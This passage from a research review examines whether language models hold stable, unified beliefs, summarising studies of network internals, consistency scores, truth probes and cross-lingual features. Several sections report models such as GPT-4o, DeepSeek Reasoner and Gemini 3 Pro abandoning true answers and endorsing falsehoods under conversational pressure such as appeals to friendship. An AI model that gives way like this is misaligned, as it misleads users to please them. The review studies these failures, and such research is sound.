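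The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set made by randomly changing the parents' networks. There was no target picture. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks produced practically identical pictures.

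The networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had no symmetrical pattern until its last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

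Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network only looks disordered because its concepts lie along combinations of neurons. They changed the weights along random directions and looked for other ways of dividing up the activations, and the difference between the networks remained.

These two networks resemble the models in the earlier thought experiment, which give the same answers by different means. No test of their pictures could distinguish them, although one has a reusable representation of symmetry and the other apparently doesn't. The difference matters only when someone changes the networks or tries to teach them something new.

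But the comparison may exaggerate the problem for language models. Every pixel of the skull was in the training data, so learning a general rule gave the second network no advantage. A language model has to predict sentences it has never seen, and shared rules help with that. People also chose the bred network through a long series of selections, and they may have preferred regular images that changed in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified representation, but leave this for future experiments. They also cite earlier work in which networks that were evolved towards a fixed target became bloated, so gradient descent may not be the main cause of the problem.

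Their evidence from language models is suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It could have learned one procedure for counting, or enough separate ones to cover both cases. A few prompts are not enough to tell which, and behaviour will become less and less informative about this as models improve.

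Kumar and colleagues cite a later analysis of the Othello model, whose internal board had looked like good evidence of a unified representation. The analysis found that the model updates the board with many narrow rules, including one that applies only after a particular move and only if two particular squares are occupied. A representation can therefore be unified, in that later layers read a single board, even when the computation that produces it is fragmented.

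Ordinary training doesn't always lead to fracture. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences from three artificial settings. Each setting had its own symbols for a cause and its two effects, a bit like rain, wet streets and umbrellas. An effect matched its cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the setting.

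If each effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the matching cause. Two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, while two that disagree cancel out and leave it at 0.5. In one setting, the researchers never trained the models to predict the cause after seeing both effects, but the models still came fairly close to the right probabilities. Their error in this case was about ten times their overall error, but far smaller than that of a random baseline.

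The models placed symbols with the same role in similar arrangements across the three settings. They also had a shared internal value for the state of the cause, and changing it altered the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Here, what a model learned in two settings carried over to the third through a common representation. But a large language model could more easily learn a separate solution for each setting, because it has more capacity than a network this small.

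### Does better organisation speed up learning?

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage unified representations directly and measure the effect on learning. They trained a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. It compresses the main network's activations or attention weights into very few numbers and then tries to rebuild them. The main network minimises

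task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how strongly it has to keep its representations easy to compress. The second network learns only from the examples that it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it might adapt to irregular representations, and the main network would have less reason to change them.

In a network that draws a butterfly, this made the neurons' patterns more regular, although success varied with the random starting weights. Sheppard and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97. In this system, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. There are 9,312 such problems, and the models trained on half of them. A model that has only memorised its half will fail on the rest, so high accuracy on the other problems is good evidence that it has learned a general method.

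The researchers trained all the models in the table below with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and speeds up grokking. They counted the training steps each model needed to reach 99% accuracy on the problems it had not trained on, and trained every version with eight different random seeds.

| What the second network compressed | Median steps | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
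| Nothing (weight decay only) | 98,000 | 1 |
| Each neuron's activity across problems | 48,000 | 2.0 |
| Each layer's neurons, one problem at a time | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| Each layer's attention weights, one problem at a time | 13,000 | 7.5 |
| Each attention link across problems | 8,000 | 12.3 |

The speed-up of about 12 times is for the best of four versions, each of which the researchers tuned by trial and error. They measured it in training steps of the main network, which leaves out the extra computation for the second network. In two versions, a control network with fixed random weights still gave speed-ups of 2.4 and 3.0 times, so part of the benefit may come from forcing the activations through a narrow channel. In another version, the fixed network kept seven of the eight models from reaching 99% within the 150,000-step limit. The trained, selective networks did best in every version,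 which suggests that learning which patterns are regular also helps.

Even so, the experiment does not show that large language models have fractured representations, or that this method would repair them. The fastest version needs a reserved position for every possible problem, which is manageable for 9,312 divisions but impossible for language. Modular division also follows one exact rule in every case, whereas much of what a language model learns is separate facts, such as people's birthdays, that no rule could compress. Finally, the experiment measured how soon a model generalised, not whether its answers agreed with one another or stayed the same when challenged. It therefore supports a link between organisation and learning, but provides little evidence about stable beliefs.

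Sheppard and colleagues suggest that large models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarely mentioned ones in fragments. They cite the regular shapes that researchers have found in models' representations of colours and the days of the week. The division may be less simple than that, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment, varied biographies of some people also made facts about others easier to retrieve. But this happened only when the two groups' biographies had a similar form, and a rarely mentioned topic may have no well-covered topic that resembles it.

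## Consistency across questions and stability under pressure

Someone who believes that Paris is in France will usually also say that Parisians vote in French elections, and will not change their mind because three strangers insist that Paris is in Italy. Researchers can test language models for both behaviours from their answers alone. A model is consistent if its answers to reworded or related questions agree, and stable if it keeps an answer when given context or arguments against it. If well-organised knowledge is harder to dislodge, a model should be most stable on the facts it answers most consistently.

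### Testing a fact by its neighbours

A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how often the answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, showed that this can mislead. They collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, they inserted invented responses from other AI agents, all giving the same plausible but wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the invented responses named him.

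Xu and colleagues propose asking about the surrounding facts as well. They built a set of 2,000 questions on science, the arts, social science and sport, and gave each one about eight "neighbours". Some neighbours are yes/no questions about the person or thing that is the right answer. Others ask about something that must be true if the answer is right, or ask the model to pick the right answer out from similar candidates by a different clue. The score for a fact is

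score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model gets the target question right, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it gets each of the m neighbours right. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' accuracies. Suppose a model always gets the target right, and gets three neighbours right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The product of the three is 0.072, and its cube root is about 0.42, so the score is 0.42. An ordinary average would have given 0.6. If all three neighbours were at 0.9, the score would be 0.9. One weak neighbour is therefore costly, and a neighbour that the model never gets right brings the score to zero.

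The argument for this score is Bayesian. Xu and colleagues suppose that a model either understands a fact in a structured way that lets it answer related questions, or has memorised the fact in isolation. Both kinds of model get the target right, so only the related questions, or neighbours, can distinguish them. Suppose a structured model gets each neighbour right with probability 0.9 and a memoriser with probability 0.5, the rate for guessing on a yes/no question. Eight correct answers to neighbours favour the structured model by (0.9/0.5)⁸, or about 110 to 1, before we allow for how common each kind of knowledge is. But this calculation leaves out a model that has memorised the target and all eight neighbours separately, which would also get everything right. A high score therefore shows that a model knows a lot about the topic, but doesn't show that it connects what it knows.

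To test whether the score predicts stability, the researchers took the facts that each model always got right and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. They applied two kinds of pressure. In the first, other agents either gave a wrong answer or stated true facts about a wrong candidate, such as Leibniz when the answer was Newton. In the second, the misleading material came from a source, ranging from a friend to an academic paper. The table gives the percentage by which accuracy fell after a single misleading item.

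| Model | Agents, low score | Agents, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

In every model, accuracy fell only half to two-thirds as much on high-scoring facts as on low-scoring ones. Accuracy on both groups stayed far above the 33.8% in the opening experiment. Even when all the agents agreed on the wrong answer, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was still 62% on low-scoring facts and 81% on high-scoring ones, so 33.8% looks like an unusually severe case.

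Models did markedly better when one agent gave the right answer among five giving the wrong one, much as one dissenter helped people resist the group in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asking a model to reason before answering had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3-30B's loss on high-scoring facts from 14.6% to 33.9% when the misleading material came from a source. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn helped in nearly every setting.

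### Connected facts or famous facts?

Some of the failures look like what isolated knowledge would produce. One model always gave Belfast as the starting point of a certain railway in Waldo County, Maine, but when asked directly, it answered that Belfast was not in Waldo County. The researchers then gave it a text that repeated this claim and placed another town, Burnham Junction, in the county. The model changed its answer about the railway to Burnham Junction. If it had connected Belfast with the county, the text would have contradicted information it already had.

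However, fame could explain much of the overall pattern. Xu and colleagues had another language model rate each fact's fame and difficulty from 1 to 10. The high-scoring facts had a median fame of about 7, compared with about 4 for the low-scoring ones, and were also easier. Training text repeats famous facts more often, which could make a model more reliable on both a fact and its neighbours even if it stored them separately. The score would then predict stability even though structure did not cause it. Ruling this out would require comparing facts of equal fame and difficulty but different scores, which Xu and colleagues do not report doing.

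Xu and colleagues' score also worked with only a fifth of the neighbours, or about two questions per fact. We would expect the same result if the score measured general familiarity with a topic. Fame could still have its effect by changing how the model represents a fact, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies change how a model encodes a person's details. Nobody has checked the activations or weights behind Xu and colleagues' facts to see whether the high-scoring ones share a representation, so the evidence for such structure is so far only behavioural.

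### Training a model to keep its answer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts more stable, using a method they call structure-aware training. It starts with a model that has learned a fact from many rewordings of the same question, and makes two copies. The teacher copy stays fixed and sees only the question. The student copy sees the question after a passage of text, which is either about related facts or taken from an unrelated web page. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities match the teacher's, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

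Σ T(y) ln(T(y) / S(y))

where T(y) and S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible output y. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while the passage has left the student at 0.5 for each. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's, which means the passage no longer affects them.

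The researchers taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had initially got wrong, and then applied the same kinds of pressure as before.

| Training | Accuracy without pressure | Average accuracy under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded questions | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Structure-aware training | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The new method nearly doubled accuracy under pressure, but part of the gain may come from extra training, because the student model had already completed the full training on reworded questions. The training passages did not have to contradict the answer, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to reject particular falsehoods.

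Despite its name, the method directly rewards ignoring context, and the results don't show whether the model became better at answering related questions. A believer should also give up a false belief when given good evidence against it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to protect a wrong answer from correction. A test of whether the method produces something like belief would have to check whether the student still accepts a reliable correction.

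### Consistency where every answer is right

Measures of consistency can easily end up measuring knowledge as well. If a model answers two related questions independently and is right 90% of the time on each, both answers will be right, and so agree, 81% of the time. At 60% accuracy, this happens only 36% of the time. The more accurate model looks more consistent even if it doesn't relate the two questions to each other.

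This may help explain a difference between two studies of model size. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used questions with known answers. It tested whether a model that accepted both a claim and a rule, such as "a whale is a mammal" and "mammals have belly buttons", also accepted the conclusion. Larger Claude and Mistral models tended to be somewhat more coherent, but Claude 1.2 was an exception, as the most accurate and coherent model of all.

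In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions on which any answer is correct, so that models that knew more had no advantage. They checked whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the preceding text grew longer. Larger size alone did not improve consistency, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did, possibly because a program or proof relies on a symbol keeping its assigned value. The models with this training also made more logical errors. A model can therefore become better at keeping to a choice while becoming worse at reasoning from it, and a single "consistency" score can obscure this.

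A guessing game is an even simpler test, because the model itself decides what is true. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly picks a target, such as a number, and answers questions about it. Another model checks the answers for contradictions, such as implying that the number is below 5 and later that it is above 5. The target shifted from turn to turn unless the researchers wrote it into the prompt.

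A transformer could choose a number and keep it secret, since attention gives later positions access to the activations at earlier ones. But the game doesn't require it to choose a number before naming one, and it may instead give whatever answer seems reasonable at each point. A person who did the same after saying "I'm thinking of a number" would not have had a number in mind. So the result is evidence against assuming that a model's reports of an unstated choice describe a lasting occurrent state.

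Consistency also applies to how a model responds when challenged. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* sets the modest standard that, on average, a model should not abandon high-confidence answers more often than low-confidence ones. Both stubborn and deferential models can meet this standard. A model that abandons 20% of its confident answers and 40% of its doubtful ones meets it, and so does one that abandons 70% and 90%. A model that abandons its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones fails, because its confidence does not make it more likely to keep an answer, as strength of belief does in a person.

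### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

People hold some beliefs so firmly that an argument against them mainly makes them suspect the argument. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that certainties such as "I have hands" make inquiry possible and are not normally open to doubt. W. V. Quine compared beliefs to a web, in which giving up a central belief would force changes to many others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models hold any beliefs this firmly by trying to get them to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5.

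Their conversations used four kinds of pressure. In some messages, the user argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing. In others, the user appealed to friendship and asked to be trusted over anonymous texts, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it was arguing, for example by predicting that it would concede a point and then change the subject. None of the messages gave evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it merely admitted uncertainty.

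They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026. The older models firmly rejected the claims at first, but all gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship were enough to change their answers. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that the two were friends and that friends should trust each other.

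Sokol and colleagues' conclusions about the newer models changed between versions of their study. In the supplement to an earlier version, they report that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted on all five claims, and that GPT-5.2 did not give way in any of 65 turns (13 per claim). In the latest version, which uses conversations of up to 20 turns, they report at least one way to make each model give way. They explain that the strongest newer models withstood the appeals and arguments that had worked before, and gave way only when the researchers went on to exploit the models' concessions and attack their style of argument.

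"At least one path" is a weak standard. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any run. They don't report how often models gave way, or how often they endorsed the falsehood instead of suspending judgement. The result shows that the models' commitments can be broken, but a model that gave way once in five long conversations could still be reliable in ordinary use.

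Sokol and colleagues argue that how the models gave way also matters. The models defended a claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out, which is why the researchers call current models "argument all the way down". Someone with a core belief can say, "I can't answer your argument, but 2 + 2 is still 4." No model did this when it gave way. This differs from how philosophers describe core beliefs, but the study did not put people through the same conversations or test less central facts, such as the capital of a small province. If models abandon those facts after two turns and arithmetic only after fifteen, they do protect central beliefs more, though not absolutely.

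The transcripts do not show whether any belief changed. GPT-5.2 offered to treat "the Earth is flat" as a premise for the conversation but refused to affirm it as a fact. Philosophers call this the distinction between acceptance and belief. Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution was false, then retracted the claim when the user demanded that it repeat it without caveats. If Gemini had stopped believing in evolution, more pressure to deny it should not have restored the belief, so Gemini had more likely been going along with the user.

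The earlier supplement also describes a conversation in which GPT-5.2, instructed to be "friendly", eventually gave the Moon landing a probability of 50%. Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that its usual firmness is a constraint on its style and not a stable view of the world. But the later version found that GPT-5.2 could also give way without the friendly persona, so it is unclear how much the persona contributed. And the model reached 50% by conceding that it could not prove its own reasoning reliable. Many people would concede the same about themselves and still act on their ordinary beliefs.

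We therefore need to know whether the concession affects anything else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a suitable test. After a model makes a false claim, the researchers ask a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim, and a judge classifies the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. For example, a model that has just called the Earth flat could be asked for the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it gives the route over the far south, it still treats the Earth as round. An answer that fits a flat Earth would be harder to interpret, because a model playing a role well would also stay consistent with its claim. After GPT-4o conceded, it described how ships recede on a flat sea, and Sokol and colleagues note that this could be reasoning from a supposition.

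### When the truth readings flip

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model still represents the Earth as round when it says otherwise. Lampinen and colleagues studied this inside Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the true answer. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to see how it represented both right and wrong answers. A linear probe fitted to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave each answer a factuality score.

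They summarised the readings as a margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, summed over the questions. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, that question contributes 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer above the true one.

The researchers' first probe flipped on "opposite day", when the user asked for reversed answers. So they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, to train the probe to score the true answer higher even when the user expected the false one. They used this more robust probe for the rest of the study.

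They replayed two role-play conversations to the model. In one, from an earlier study, an assistant comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, an assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. In both cases, the margin held for general facts but became negative for the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed similarly.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
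| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because scoring the consciousness questions requires assuming that a model has no subjective experience.

The readings changed in a similar way when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using someone else's script. They also had a language model write an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

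Clearly labelled fiction had much less effect. After the assistant wrote a story, at a user's request, about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. The readings changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the model under test becomes conscious, but still far less than after the conversation. The content of the text therefore mattered less than whether the model seemed to treat it as its own assertion.

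The researchers also added a turn to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier answers. The readings then moved substantially back towards the truth, but not all the way. Oddly, the margin for general facts shrank, although the model still answered almost 95% of those questions correctly.

Larger models were not more resistant to these changes. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker flips, and the four-billion-parameter one hardly changed, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. The opposite-day effect also appeared in Qwen3-14B, but that model answered too few questions correctly to be worth testing on the longer conversations. The results come from a few conversations and mainly from one family of models.

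### Changed belief, role-play or a broken probe?

Persuasion is a poor explanation for these results. The model's answers and internal readings did move together, and only on the topic under discussion, as they would in a person who had been persuaded. If its beliefs changed, the change could only be in occurrent belief, because the fixed weights rule out a change in standing belief. But nobody had given the model any evidence about chakras. Its readings also swung back and forth, whereas a person arguing both sides of a debate doesn't come to believe each side while speaking for it.

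Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which a conversation cues the model to play a character and its representations reorganise to fit that role. This accounts for the swings between the two debaters, the quick partial recovery when the character becomes a critic, and the weak effect of stories, where the assistant's role is that of an author. It also explains why a replayed script works about as well as a live conversation, since a script assigns a role just as clearly.

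Role-play explains why the readings changed, but not what they measure. A good actor playing an astrologer still knows that the stars don't decide people's marriages. If the model is like that actor, it should keep a representation of the truth that the role doesn't change, and the probe has failed to detect it. If it keeps none, "role-play" may be the wrong term, because it implies that the model still knows the truth while playing the part.

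This makes the third possibility, that the probe stopped measuring truth, a serious concern. Adding opposite-day examples stopped the probe from following one kind of expected answer, but it could still have learned something like "what this speaker would stand by". That matches the truth on plain questions and on opposite day, but reverses when the speaker is a mystic. Such a probe would also stay steady on general facts, because a mystic agrees that sound does not travel through a vacuum. The usual tests of whether truth probes transfer across topics would not detect the problem, because they change the topic of the question but not the speaker.

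Earlier work gives another reason to distrust such readings in context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, probed Llama 2 and OLMo models on claims that followed a premise. For example, the claim that New York has its shortest days in December followed the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere. Relevant premises moved the readings in the right direction. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average reading for supported claims rose from 0.50 to 0.78. But an unrelated premise typically moved that probe's reading about 90% as far as the relevant one did, and a string of random characters moved it just as far. Probes trained on claims with their premises were less sensitive to irrelevant text, but an unrelated premise still had more than half the effect of a relevant one.

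The same study also found evidence that the models partly use these directions to work out what follows from a premise, rather than only to reflect the final answer. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations for a true premise towards falsehood, the reading for the claim it supported fell by up to ten percentage points, and the reading for a claim it contradicted rose. The version of OLMo trained to follow instructions was also more likely than the original to treat whatever the text had asserted as true, even against its own assessment. If that holds for newer models, assistant training may make the flips in Gemma more likely.

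Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer, so they could not test the readings' causal role. In a separate experiment, they steered the model along a different direction, read just before the answer. Steering along this direction normally makes the model more likely to say "yes". It made the model more likely to say "no" after the chakras conversation, but worked as usual after the consciousness conversation, so the direction cannot have a single fixed meaning.

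The readings seem to have changed mainly because the model was playing a role and the probe partly follows the role. A more decisive experiment would fit a new probe to answers given in many different roles, with the truth held fixed, and test it in roles it has not seen. If that probe tracked the truth about chakras even while the model denied it, the model would resemble the actor. If no such probe worked, we would have to conclude that the model's occurrent representation of truth depends on whom it is portraying. In either case, the current probes would still be a poor way to detect that a model has persuaded itself of something over a long conversation.

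### Updating beliefs by moving through a space

These flips may be an extreme case of something models do whenever they read. Many researchers describe learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference, in which a model weighs hypotheses about what it is reading and shifts the weights as the text goes on. In symbols,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

where x is the text so far, y is the model's next output, and the sum runs over the hypotheses c. The formula doesn't say what the hypotheses are or how they relate to one another. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, propose that they form a space with few dimensions, in which similar concepts lie close together. A belief state is then a spread of probability over this space, and reading a text traces a path through it.

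They tested the idea on emotions in short stories, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the result was 7, which they rescaled to 0.7. The ratings followed the plots. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there.

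The model's activations contained this information even without a question about emotions. Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on the story alone and fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each sentence. On new stories, the probes predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1.

They then compressed both the ratings and the activations into simple maps and measured the distances between emotions on each. The two sets of distances were correlated (r = 0.92). The map of the ratings also matched (r = 0.93) one based on how people judge emotion words, with dimensions running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Six emotions give only 15 distances to compare, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, but film-like genres such as tragedy and adventure gave a similar result. A set of arbitrary, unrelated concepts showed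 less structure.

The maps also helped to predict the side effects of steering. Pushing the activations towards sadness raised the model's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and in general the effect on an emotion depended on its distance from the target emotion (r = 0.65). Steering along a probe's direction in one layer did little because later layers corrected for it. This correction is a small kind of stability, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for evidence that the model did not use the direction. The researchers had to steer seven layers at once when using the probe's direction, but a vector made by subtracting average activations worked in a single layer.

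"Belief" here means only the model's judgement of a story's tone. The experiment did not test whether the model would maintain that judgement when challenged or draw conclusions from it. Bigelow and colleagues also chose the concepts by hand and treated each as a property of the whole story, so their method could not represent, for example, a cheerful villain in a sad story.

Still, the Bayesian picture suggests how a conversation could flip a model's answers on some facts but not others. Suppose a model starts out giving odds of 1 to 99 that the assistant in the text is a mystic rather than an ordinary, factual one, and that a mystic is ten times as likely as an ordinary assistant to give each mystical reply. After two such replies, the odds are 100 to 99, and after three they are about 10 to 1. Answers about chakras would then change quickly, while answers about sound in a vacuum would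 stay the same, because both kinds of assistant give the same ones. A requested story would shift the odds little, since ordinary assistants write fantastic stories too.

These numbers are invented, and Bigelow and colleagues did not study conversations or factual claims, but researchers could test the account in Gemma. If it is right, the activations should show a rising estimate of what kind of speaker is talking, and the readings for disputed facts should flip when that estimate flips, even in conversations that never mention those facts.

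## Transfer across languages, tasks and models

Suppose developers finetune a model on English documents that place Paris in Italy, and then ask it in French where Paris is. It should answer "Italie" if it uses one representation of Paris for both languages, and "France" if it has a separate copy for French. Similarly, a change that a model learns in one task should appear in another if the two tasks share a representation, but not if each has its own copy. Some evidence of this kind has already come up. Falsehoods implanted with documents carried over into code and recipes, while truth probes carried over to some subjects but not others.

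A shared representation and successful transfer can occur together without one causing the other. A model trained on a fact in two languages could answer correctly in both by using separate copies of the fact. Transfer can also fail even when the languages or tasks share most of the computation, for example if finetuning changes only the final step, which selects an English word. To show that the shared representation causes transfer, researchers have to change it and test whether performance on both tasks changes. To show that learning transfers at all, they have to control the training text so that the model could have learned the fact in only one language.

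### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced how it reached the answer and directly changed the part of the process that the three languages shared.

To do the tracing, the researchers trained a stand-in for the model's MLP neurons, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They then worked out which features raised or lowered which others on each prompt. Because the stand-in only approximates the original, they treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

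The diagrams for the three languages were very similar. Some features detected that the question was about opposites, others detected smallness, and together they activated features for largeness. The model then chose a word in the right language. Other features tracked the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three diagrams.

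The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time.

| Part | Replacement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Features for "synonym" in place of "opposite" | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | Features for heat in place of smallness | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

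The replacement features for "synonym" and for heat came from English prompts, yet they changed the French and Chinese answers in the right way. This is good causal evidence that the three languages share these parts of the computation. The synonym features did need to be unnaturally strong. They were set to six times their usual strength and began to work at about four times, a threshold that was similar in each language.

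However, the experiment changed activations during a single run, not what the model had learned. The result makes transfer of learning likely, but the experiment did not measure it. The meaning of "small" is also an easy case, because text in any language contains many examples of it.

To measure how common shared features are, the team ran the model on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If 100 features respond to an English paragraph, 80 respond to its French translation and 60 respond to both, the total is 120 features and the overlap is 0.5. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, but those in the middle layers were shared much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher proportion of shared features than a smaller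 model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic reports that the proportion was more than twice as high. These counts show that the same features are active, but not that they have the same effects. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The model's shared features for largeness connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese counterparts, which depend more on extra features that select a word in the right language. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

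### Facts a model knows in one language and misses in another

Models recall facts less consistently across languages than they find opposites. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts about subjects such as currencies, religions and musicians' instruments, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model completed only 21.3% of the prompts correctly.

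They used the logit lens to look for where the model failed. This method multiplies a middle layer's vector by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, to see which words the model would predict there. When the model correctly completed a Japanese version of "The main religion in Thailand is", the English word "Buddhism" typically rose in the ranking from about layer 10 and came top near layer 21. The Japanese word overtook it only in the last layers. The wrong answers fell into two groups.

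| What happened | Share of all prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Right answer | 21.3% |
| Right English word in the middle layers, wrong answer at the end | 17.1% |
| No right English word in the middle layers | 61.6% |

In the 17.1% of cases, the model retrieved the fact but failed to express it. A poor vocabulary explains only some of these failures, because the model could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked to. It used the same late layers for translating and answering questions, but its neurons in those layers behaved quite differently, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The researchers subtracted the average activations on factual prompts from those on translation prompts and added the difference to the residual stream at layer 21. This increased how often the model converted the right English word into the right final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%.

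The larger group of errors starts earlier, while the model is still passing information about the relation to the last position. At layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at that position for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. So the model seems less likely to identify the relation in a Japanese question, and then it doesn't look up the answer. Lu and colleagues strengthened the earlier step with a second vector, derived from prompts with a few worked examples. With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

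The researchers added the same two vectors for every question, so the vectors could not have supplied the missing facts. The facts must already have been in the weights, but the model often failed to retrieve them when the question was not in English. Someone who thinks of a standing belief as a stored item could say that the model has the belief but can't always retrieve it. For a dispositionalist, a model that reliably answers "Buddhism" in English and something else in Japanese is another in-between case.

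Lu and colleagues describe the middle layers as "English-centric". This may conflict less than it seems to with the multilingual features in Claude, because the logit lens shows only words. A feature that represents Buddhism in every language, but connects most strongly to the English word, would show up as English.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that leading models through other languages before they answered helped them recall facts they could not reach directly, without any change to their parameters. This worked both for facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language and for facts it covers in every language tested, so even a fact that was available in the language of the question can be hard to recall in that language.

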